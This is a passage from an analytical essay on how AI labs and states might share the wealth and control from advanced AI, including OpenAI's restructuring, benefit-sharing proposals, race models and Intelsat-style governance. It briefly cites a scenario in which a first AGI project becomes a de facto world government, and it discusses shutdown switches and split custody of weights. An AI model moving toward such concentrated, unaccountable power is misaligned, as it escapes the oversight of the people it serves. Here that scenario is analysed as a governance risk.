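On these assumptions, the Foundation does better from its shares than it would have under the caps until OpenAI has paid out about 1.35 times the total of the capped claims. Beyond that point the caps would have given it more, and the warrant would have to be very large to close the gap at $5 trillion. The nonprofit gave up most of its claim on an extreme windfall in exchange for a sure share of ordinary success. That may be a sensible trade for a charity that wants to make grants soon, but it is weakest as a way of sharing the gains from AGI if the windfall is extreme, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for.

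Not For Private Gain makes a similar judgement. It says the cap had limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, and that removing it let the Foundation spend money sooner. By September 2026 it put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, of which the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over a year. It also asks where OpenAI would get the 5% of its shares it has offered the US government. If they came from the Foundation, OpenAI would be using assets committed to one public promise to fulfil another.

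### What the attorneys general obtained

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to serve, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, could therefore object to the restructuring, and OpenAI made commitments to both to avoid objections.

The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not join the company's board. OpenAI also had to appoint another director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It chose the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*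 says the appointment met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

There is some evidence that these powers work. At a trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. The trial was for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The recapitalisation remained in place after the trial. Not For Private Gain was still treating the Foundation as the controlling shareholder in September, and by then OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public.

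The terms have gaps, however. The Foundation's control lasts only as long as it keeps a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the rights of those shares. A change to the Charter is not on that list, so OpenAI could rewrite the promise to stand aside without giving notice, although the attorneys general might argue that they relied on the version in force in 2025. They have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

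Directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, so its wording matters too. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the restructured OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission.

Microsoft came out of the negotiations with firmer rights than the public did. In 2019 it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Excluding AGI acted as another kind of cap, because Microsoft would have had no commercial rights to the most valuable product. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, through 2032.

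Microsoft, a competitor that develops its own AI models, has secured a share of OpenAI's profits and access to its best technology through a contract it could negotiate and enforce. Any lab that OpenAI stood aside to help would also have to take Microsoft's access into account.

### What an amendable promise is worth to a rival

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Unlike OpenAI's profit cap, which ended when investors wanted ordinary shares, Anthropic's restraint now depends on its rivals' position and is weakest when the race is close.

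Companies have respectable reasons to keep the freedom to change their promises. OpenAI wrote the Charter when nobody knew what a leading AI lab would look like, and a rule that made sense then could do harm later. Altman argues that the company can meet an unpredictable future only by being ready to update its positions. But a promise works as insurance for rivals only if it still holds when the unexpected happens.

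In the example of two equal labs with a 20% added chance of disaster, the winner had to hand over about 29 of its 100 to make restraint worthwhile. If the labs think a promise has a 70% chance of lasting until the race ends, the winner would have to promise about 42. If they think the chance is below 58%, even an equal split is not enough, because a 58% chance of receiving 50 is worth 29.

OpenAI's record gives some idea of how a corporate promise's chances of surviving change, though nobody can put a figure on them. The company's cap on returns lasted six and a half years. The cap mattered little while OpenAI was small, and OpenAI removed it when extraordinary profits had become easier to imagine and investors had more to lose from it. The promise to stand aside has lasted longer, but OpenAI has never had to act on it, and OpenAI alone decides whether it must.

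Attorneys general could object to the restructuring on the public's behalf, and they kept the nonprofit in control when OpenAI had planned otherwise. No one plays that role for a rival lab relying on the Charter. The rival could hold OpenAI to a promise only if it had its own contract with OpenAI, or if both labs had accepted an arrangement that prevented either from changing the terms alone.

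## What could states offer a rival that holds back?

No court could make a great power pay its rival, but a government has more to bargain with than a company does. It can supply chips, relax export controls, transfer tax revenue or promise military protection.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort what a state could share into three kinds. In a shorter summary under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe the trade-offs:

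| What a state shares | Examples | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, data, training for engineers, know-how | Recipients can develop their own AI | Spreads technology with military uses and may slow the giver |
| Access to finished systems | Cheaper subscriptions, models that anyone can download | Fairly easy to arrange | Needs safeguards against misuse |
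| Financial proceeds | Part of company profits or taxes, a global fund that owns AI shares | Recipients can spend the money as they like | Hard to set up, and gives recipients no part in developing AI |

Dennis and colleagues call all of this benefit sharing, though a large transfer of chips or know-how would be control sharing.

The giver can take back some of these things more easily than others. A company can cut off a foreign customer's access to a model in minutes, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or chips already running in another country. A giver worried about cheating will prefer something it can switch off, but its ability to do so should worry a recipient that has given up its own programme. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws them.

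### How firm is the claim about racing?

Dennis and colleagues find three broad motives for sharing. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries, and some want those countries to develop and regulate technology on their own terms, which they call technological self-determination. Leading AI states may also share to serve foreign policy goals, such as slowing a race, winning allies, and rewarding countries that adopt safety standards.

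The familiar argument is that a promised share of AI gains lowers the cost of losing a race. "If those commitments are credible", they write, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the benefits than by entering a risky winner-takes-all race. They cite Michel Justen, a researcher who separates sharing benefits from sharing power. They explain why a promised share could slow a race but give no example of one doing so. Their warning that some kinds of sharing could intensify a race rests on formal models, so neither effect has been observed in practice.

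There is better evidence that states share technology for reasons other than securing a rival's restraint. The United States shares satellite position data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions. Rivals will evidently share technology when doing so protects both of them, but Washington isn't providing that data in exchange for Chinese restraint. China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to expand AI skills and access in developing countries. Those pledges suggest that both governments see sharing as a way to win partners.

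Dennis and colleagues also apply the race argument to the easier case, in which leading states offer benefits to countries without the most advanced AI in return for not developing it. They treat competitors separately, suggesting that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competing states restricted benefits to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. They expect that to be harder politically and riskier for security.

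### Four offers

O'Keefe, who led the work on the windfall clause, proposed "Chips for Peace" in a 2024 article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It is named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. Under the proposal, member states would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. Their influence would come mainly from controlling the supply of chips.

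In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, scale up quickly and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment, to gain a clear lead and military superiority. The coalition would also offer the benefits of powerful AI to a growing group of supporters, until even its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the contest.

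Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, reject a halt because AI differs from nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up medicines, inventions and growth. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could in principle end the race by giving its best model to the country behind. But each government would suspect the other of hiding a better one.

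Goldstein and Salib propose merging a top American lab with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and putting both governments' AI investment into the joint lab. If that lab stays ahead of everyone else, neither country has a better model to hide. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, about equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

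Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), take the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI argues that nobody yet knows how to build AI far cleverer than people without risking human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and restrict some research. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its executive council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. Other countries might receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, or face sanctions if they refused.

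| Proposal | The offer | Who receives it | What they do in return | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Benefits of safe advanced AI | Member states above all | Regulate AI at home and help to keep dangerous AI from non-members | While they remain members |
| Amodei's coalition | Benefits of powerful AI | Supporters first, adversaries last | Back the coalition or, for adversaries, stop competing | As the coalition builds its lead |
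| Joint laboratory | The best model and about half the compute to run it | The United States and China | Pool researchers, knowledge and investment | Throughout development |
| MIRI draft agreement | Mutual restraint and joint leadership for the two powers, security and infrastructure for others | All members | Stop large training runs and some research | From the start of a halt that could last decades |

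### What a close rival would gain

China is the United States' close rival, and by holding back it would give up a real chance of winning. In the example of two equal labs, the loser needed between 29% and half of the prize, depending on how much danger racing added. For a state, much of the prize is protection from the other side's weapons, and cheap access to a chatbot is poor compensation for losing that. Goldstein and Salib write that coming second could mean "annihilation" if war broke out.

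Chips for Peace would do little for China while it remained outside, and joining would probably mean accepting rules that the United States and its allies had written. Under Amodei's proposal, the coalition would make its offer to adversaries when they could no longer compete, so the offer would insure China against losing only if the coalition fixed the terms now and China believed them. Meanwhile, the coalition's pursuit of military superiority would raise the stakes. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state falling behind in such a race has a strong incentive to attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent.

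The joint laboratory gives China much more, because both countries get the same AI at the same time. But that advantage depends on the lab staying ahead. Merging OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave Google, Anthropic and many Chinese companies competing, so the governments would have to outspend those companies or hold them back. Either country could also start a secret national project from the joint lab's model, with researchers who knew how it was made. Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the two governments would settle a dispute over whether a model was safe to release.

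Under the MIRI draft, each power would hold back mainly in exchange for the other's restraint. That could benefit China greatly, since Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up America's technological lead. But the agreement would also constrain China. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, used about four times as much training compute as the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

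### When help narrows the lead

Giving a rival chips or models could reassure it and also help it to catch up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, the leader's lead divided by the laggard's enmity. A benefit for the loser lowers e, but sharing technology can lower Δ as well. The numbers below are illustrative:

| What the leader does | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
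|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Promises money | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Shares technology that halves its lead | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Shares technology that cuts its lead to a quarter | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Blocks the laggard's chips and doubles its lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Does the same, but frightens the laggard | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

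A technology transfer that halves the lead makes the race safer only if it more than halves enmity. The last two rows show the risk in Amodei's strategy. A longer lead gives the leader room to be careful, but that benefit disappears if the laggard comes to see defeat as equal to disaster. The model leaves out sabotage and war, which would make a frightened laggard even more dangerous.

States could answer this objection by sharing things that do little to speed up AI development, such as medical applications or tools for defending computer networks. Ordinary access to a general-purpose model is riskier, because a developer can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, a White House memorandum alleged in 2026 that foreign actors, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale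 campaigns" to distil American models. The White House is an interested party, but its allegation shows why Washington might see even paid access as help for a competitor.

A state could also supply chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues would have monitors check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and the same checks could apply to donated chips. Current tools fall well short of that. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, but the company makes the feature optional and opposes a legal requirement to use it. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing.

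### A state with no frontier programme

A country far from the frontier gives up much less by staying out. Suppose its programme would have a 2% chance of winning a prize of 100. Before costs, and ignoring the danger of disaster, the programme is worth about 2, so a modest benefit could outweigh it. Many countries have never trained a model near the MIRI draft's limits and would lose little at first by accepting them.

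These countries still matter to a bargain between the two leading powers. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Smaller states can also help police an agreement, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold important parts of the chip supply chain, and South-East Asian countries host data centres that Chinese companies have used.

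In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) worry mainly about dependence. They fear that sharing will become another contest for influence between the United States and China, and that the countries they call the Global Majority will have to choose a supplier. They want those countries to use what leverage they have, such as India's large market for American AI companies, to obtain both advanced systems and the means to build their own.

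That aim conflicts with slowing a race. Dennis and colleagues warn that forbidding recipients to develop competing models could undermine their independence, but a state that paid others to stay out of the race would be buying just such a ban. Money is the best compromise, because a recipient can spend it on hospitals, power stations or AI that doesn't compete at the frontier.

The bargain must also offer recipients something they would not get anyway. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling. A country with good free models, or with two powers competing to supply it, has little reason to accept conditions. The offer matters more to countries that AI companies already exclude. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main services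 in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus or Syria.

### Would payments reward states for starting programmes?

If leading states pay others to give up AI programmes, a government might start one just to be paid for stopping. Dennis and colleagues do not include this among their five main challenges, but the example above illustrates the problem. A state there could accept a payment of about 2 to abandon a programme with a 2% chance of success. If a convincing imitation of that programme cost only 1, a government with no interest in winning would profit by building it.

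Paying every country without a programme on the same terms would remove that incentive, but it would be expensive. Fifty states receiving 2 each would use up the whole prize, and a smaller payment to everyone would not satisfy the few states with serious programmes. Access to finished models is cheaper to offer widely, since copies are free and only the computing power to run them costs money.

The payers could instead reward only programmes that existed before a past date. They would have to choose the date without warning, because announcing a future deadline would set off a rush to qualify. Threats of sanctions also make a programme less profitable, and a state that cannot buy many chips would struggle to pretend it has a serious one. A close rival already has a programme, but it might speed up before negotiations to get a better deal, which is a reason to agree on its share early.

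### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but they have not publicly discussed dividing the gains. They agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI and met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post (2026). Officials discussed AI again in September, alongside trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as constructive.

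At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, according to a White House fact sheet reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The next meeting was to take place by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. The reference to "benefits" leaves room to discuss sharing them, but the announcement went no further.

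In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described narrower aims for dialogue with China on AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week.

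They met there on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. That report mentions neither a separate session of the dialogue nor the agreement on basic safety measures that BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He and Xi expected to meet again at the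 G20 summit in Miami in December.

American chip policy has been less consistent. In late 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, an advanced chip but not its best. Reuters reports that his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. The government received a 25% cut of the H200 sales, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. Washington was letting a close rival buy resources for building AI in return for money, with no reported condition that China slow down.

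In November the United States tightened the rules. Foreign companies that use Nvidia hardware now need an American licence to rent significant computing power to Chinese customers, and those with existing contracts have 90 days to obtain one or drop the customers. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that such rentals supplied 24% of China's AI computing power. Exports of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, also need licences. Beijing threatened countermeasures. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would preserve the American lead.

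Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports dialogue but argues that Washington should not loosen export controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, because safety work done as a half-hearted concession will fail. He recommends that each country improve safety for its own reasons while the two exchange methods and warnings. His objection is strongest for work that depends on effort and honesty, such as looking for hidden dangers in a model. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to trade for chips or money, because inspectors can check it without judging anyone's sincerity.

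Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other a share of AI gains in return for going slower. The nearest thing to an official offer has gone to countries outside the race. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to use such arrangements to gain support for their own approaches to AI.

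## Is a share of the wealth enough, or must losers share control?

Most of the offers that people have urged states to make would give a rival money, technology or access but leave the winner in charge. Whether a loser could accept such an offer depends on what it fears. Very fast growth could let the winner cheaply compensate a loser that mainly fears being poor, but it does much less for one that fears being at the winner's mercy.

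### The case for wealth

Suppose advanced AI makes the world economy twenty times larger and the loser of the race gets 10% of it. The loser would then have twice today's entire world output. If it produces a fifth of the world's output now, it would be ten times as rich, even though its share had halved. The winner would keep eighteen times today's output, so it could afford to be generous.

People also tend to value an extra dollar less as they get richer. The engineer Eric Drexler (2018) combined the two points in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title joins "utopia" to "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler wants rivals to plan for futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

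In his example, two parties divide a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. He then lets the stock grow by half, and by a factor of 1,000. He measures satisfaction on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. The table works this out for two parties that each start with half of the stock:

| Growth in total resources | Division | Richer party's wealth, compared with today | Its gain in satisfaction | Other party's wealth, compared with today |
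|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.5 times | 0.41 | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 90% to one party | 2.7 times | 0.99 | 0.3 times |
| Thousandfold | Equal | 1,000 times | 6.9 | 1,000 times |
| Thousandfold | 90% to one party | 1,800 times | 7.5 | 200 times |

With 50% growth, a party that takes 90% of the combined wealth gains more than twice as much satisfaction as it would from an equal split, and the other ends up with less than a third of what it has now. With thousandfold growth, taking 90% instead of half adds less than a tenth to the first party's gain in satisfaction, and it still risks a fight. If a failed attempt left that party with only what it has today, trying would be a mistake whenever the chance of failure was above 8%. With 50% growth, that threshold would be 59%. A rival that values money this way should also accept a smaller payment for holding back.

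On a logarithmic scale, moving from half of the total to 90% adds the same 0.59 to a party's satisfaction whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold. After thousandfold growth, the step looks small only in comparison with the gain since today. In a 2024 article of the same name, Drexler concedes that his argument depends on judging the outcomes from today's position and deciding about the whole expansion at once. If governments bargained over each year's growth separately, they might fight as hard each time as they would now. This is a reason to agree on the shares early, and Drexler wants unofficial talks to prepare draft agreements before the growth begins. He says the policies would have to be acceptable to both the American military and the Chinese Communist Party.

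### What growth cannot multiply

Growth can make every country richer, but military strength is relative. In the example of twentyfold growth, the loser has more than the entire world has today, but the winner has nine times as much as the loser and can afford a much larger arms industry.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that abundance might largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict, but they also report fears that AI could locate and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent, its ability to strike back after an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such methods, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Even so, a state that wrongly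 feared losing its deterrent might be quick to attack in a crisis.

A government can also fall while its country gets rich. A ruling party that lost the race might worry that the winner would use AI to spy on its officials, turn its citizens against it or support its opponents. Higher incomes at home would do little to calm that fear.

Losers given a share of the wealth would still have less influence over the future. *AGI and World Government*, a note from the research group Forethought, suggests that if AI improved itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could gradually become the world's government in all but name. A wealthy loser would then live under rules it had no part in making, and would have no way to collect its share if the winner stopped paying.

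Drexler writes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", but he believes that good enough defences could keep a country safe beside a much richer one. If both sides could build such defences, safety would no longer depend on relative power, and a share of the wealth might be enough. He says this conclusion needs more investigation. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect AI to favour attack instead, because it could help attackers invent new biological weapons. The case for sharing wealth alone is therefore much stronger if defence is easier than attack, and nobody knows whether advanced AI will make it so.

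### What benefits could buy, and what power could buy

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing from control sharing, which he calls power sharing. He writes as an adviser to the United States and asks what it could get from other countries in return for each.

He thinks benefits could persuade countries to join a coalition like the one in Chips for Peace, and might also persuade a competitor to make limited promises. The United States could offer narrow AI models that are more useful for defence than attack. In return, the competitor would stop certain high-risk projects and agree not to steal American model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

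Persuading China to stop developing extremely advanced AI altogether would probably take more than a share of the wealth. Justen points out that the United States could later break the agreement and keep a powerful technology to itself, leaving China with little in return for stopping. If tensions were high, China might prefer to attack American data centres before that could happen. He therefore thinks the United States may have to share power, for example by handing over the weights of its best models, sharing offensive military technology or giving China a veto over how it develops and uses AI.

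A veto would be valuable to China in itself, and it would also make the other promises easier to believe. Annual payments would not give China similar protection, because they can end.

Justen calls the line between sharing benefits and sharing power blurry because the same gift can count as either. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver cannot take back would strengthen a rival, which could spend it on weapons or chips. A "seat at the table" is a benefit if it brings invitations to conferences on AI ethics, and power if its holder can block the release of a model. He also warns that sharing even a defensive technology, such as better missile defence, could upset the deterrence that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

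He also lists assurances that would transfer nothing, such as a promise by the United States not to carry out certain kinds of surveillance, or guarantees about how it would treat another country's party leaders. These directly address political survival, but their value depends on whether the country giving them can be trusted.

### Forms of shared control

Several parties could share control of an AI system through votes, vetoes, custody of the system or limits on its use. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions, suggest building systems designed for shared control. Each competitor has a reason to build a powerful system first if only one party can control it, and sharing control would somewhat reduce that pressure.

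A party with a tenth of the votes can bargain over a project's direction but can be outvoted on a matter vital to it, whereas a veto lets a party stop what it fears most without running anything. Critch and Krueger describe an exchange of this kind between two imaginary organisations, the Alpha and Beta Institutes. Alpha worries that Beta will take risks with a new technology, so it gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in return for similar control over Beta's.

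Joint custody makes such rights harder to ignore. In the simplest version, a system runs only after several parties enter their passwords. The parties could also divide the trained model into components and keep them in different places, or encrypt the weights and split the key so that no government could unlock them alone. The protection is weakest while the system is running, because whoever owns the computers may be able to copy the unlocked weights.

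Limits on how the AI is used could be written into the agreement or built into the AI. Justen suggests that the United States might promise not to build certain offensive capabilities, or might build a model that refuses commands to threaten other countries. The other parties would need to inspect the model closely enough to know that it would refuse.

The most ambitious design is an AI that answers to a committee. Critch and Krueger imagine a system that takes in several users' beliefs and values and finds plans they can all accept, even when they disagree about the facts. Members would need a reason to report their wishes honestly and a private place to discuss whether to shut the system down. If two labs each expect to win the race, Critch and Krueger suggest that a trusted outside service could help settle which one is more likely to. The labs could then merge, with the likely winner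 getting slightly more influence.

Shared control can make AI safer even if nobody is racing. Suppose one government would accept some risk of catastrophe to advance a political cause. Its partner would face the same danger without caring about the cause, so it would have good reason to object.

### How Intelsat divided the votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how a leader, the United States, shared control of a strategic technology. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and manage a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it chose a joint project largely because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the contest for influence, especially in developing countries.

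Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. The agreement limited later members to a combined 17% and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the United States could not pass them without some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The network covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

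The allies also received a return on their investment and free access to the project's inventions and technical data. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The main concession the United States made for its early dominance was a promise to renegotiate. Under the new terms, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and COMSAT gave up management after a transition.

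Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a leader will give allies a real say in decisions, and even accept a smaller say for itself later. But the Soviet Union was not a member, and it set up a small competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. The members' armed forces ran their own satellites, so Intelsat votes did not cover the most sensitive military systems. Everyone also expected the American technological lead to shrink, which made a promise to renegotiate valuable to the allies. Forethought notes that the United States might be less willing to make a similar deal over AI if its lead were growing.

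### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. The author offers the plan tentatively, as work in progress.

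The ownership shares, which also determine the votes, would be as follows:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later members, companies and individuals who buy in | 23% |

The plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would let the United States make everyday decisions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company, limiting the AI's aims or releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. According to the series, limiting other countries' influence to a few decisions should make the plan more acceptable to the United States and less prone to deadlock.

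The nine founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds required, so they could outvote the rest of the world. Companies and individuals would get no votes for their shares. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds rule by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out.

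Physical safeguards would back up the votes, to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI had been built. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the founders would encrypt the model weights and each hold a part, and nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

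The author assumes that Washington would refuse to have China as a founder, though China could join later. If it stayed out, stopped training frontier models and avoided aggression against members, it would share in the 10% of the project set aside for countries in good standing. Half of that is divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would own about 0.9% of the project. Even if the world economy grew twentyfold and the project's profits equalled all of its output, China's share would be worth about 18% of today's world output, roughly what China produces now. The American share would be worth more than ten times today's world output.

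A country in good standing would also get cheap but restricted access to AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. China would have no say in whether the project kept that promise.

### What sharing control would cost

Giving more parties the power to stop a shared AI system makes needless shutdowns more likely. Suppose each of nine governments has an independent 5% chance each year of deciding to shut the system down by mistake or for selfish reasons. If any one of them can do so alone, there is a 37% chance of at least one needless shutdown each year. Critch and Krueger warn that frequent shutdowns could make a shared system useless, and that a sudden shutdown could be dangerous once society depended on it. Requiring six governments to agree would almost remove the problem, but a single threatened government could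 then no longer protect itself by stopping the system.

Slow decisions could also let an outsider overtake the project. To prevent this, Forethought proposes making the project's training runs three or even ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which would bring AGI sooner. The author accepts earlier AGI in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses, but the plan would be dangerous if the members then failed to agree on a pause.

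Leaks are another risk, because every additional government brings more people who could steal the technology or pass it on. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace may have helped nuclear weapons spread. The danger is greater if a rival receives model weights, which it can use to catch up, than if it receives only a veto.

Sharing control among a few governments might also leave everyone else worse off. The nine founding countries in the Forethought plan have less than a tenth of the world's population, and its author admits that the arrangement is unjust to most people. The author hopes that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to turn into a dictatorship than one country would, since each member would insist on protection against the others. But members with a monopoly could agree to serve themselves. Critch and Krueger list collusion and groupthink among the dangers of joint governance.

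Most importantly, sharing control requires the leader to give up more than money. By Drexler's reasoning, a country twenty times as rich would hardly miss a tenth of its income. But a rival's veto could stop it from doing anything the rival opposed, and the freedom to act without permission may be why it entered the race.

### What each kind of loser would need

The difference between companies and states shows up clearly in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. In it, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the loser's enmity. Take a lead of 0.2 and a loser that would get nothing without a deal, which gives an enmity of 1, a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. The two sides then agree to split the wealth equally, and the winner keeps all of the power. The percentages below are illustrative:

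| How much of the value of winning is wealth | Enmity after an equal split of the wealth | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 1 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.27 | 73% |

A company is usually closer to the first row. The law still protects a firm that loses a race, and its employees can find other jobs. Its investors mostly want a return, so a fixed share of the winner's profits or stock could be enough for them.

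The people who run a losing lab may want more than a share of the wealth. Critch and Krueger describe two teams that each believe their own approach to AI is safer. Money doesn't ease the fear that a careless rival will cause a disaster. A lab with that fear would want to see the winner's safety tests and have the right to delay a release, which an exchange like the one between Alpha and Beta could provide. If a company could overpower governments as well as competitors, its rivals would have the same fears as states, and money would no longer be enough.

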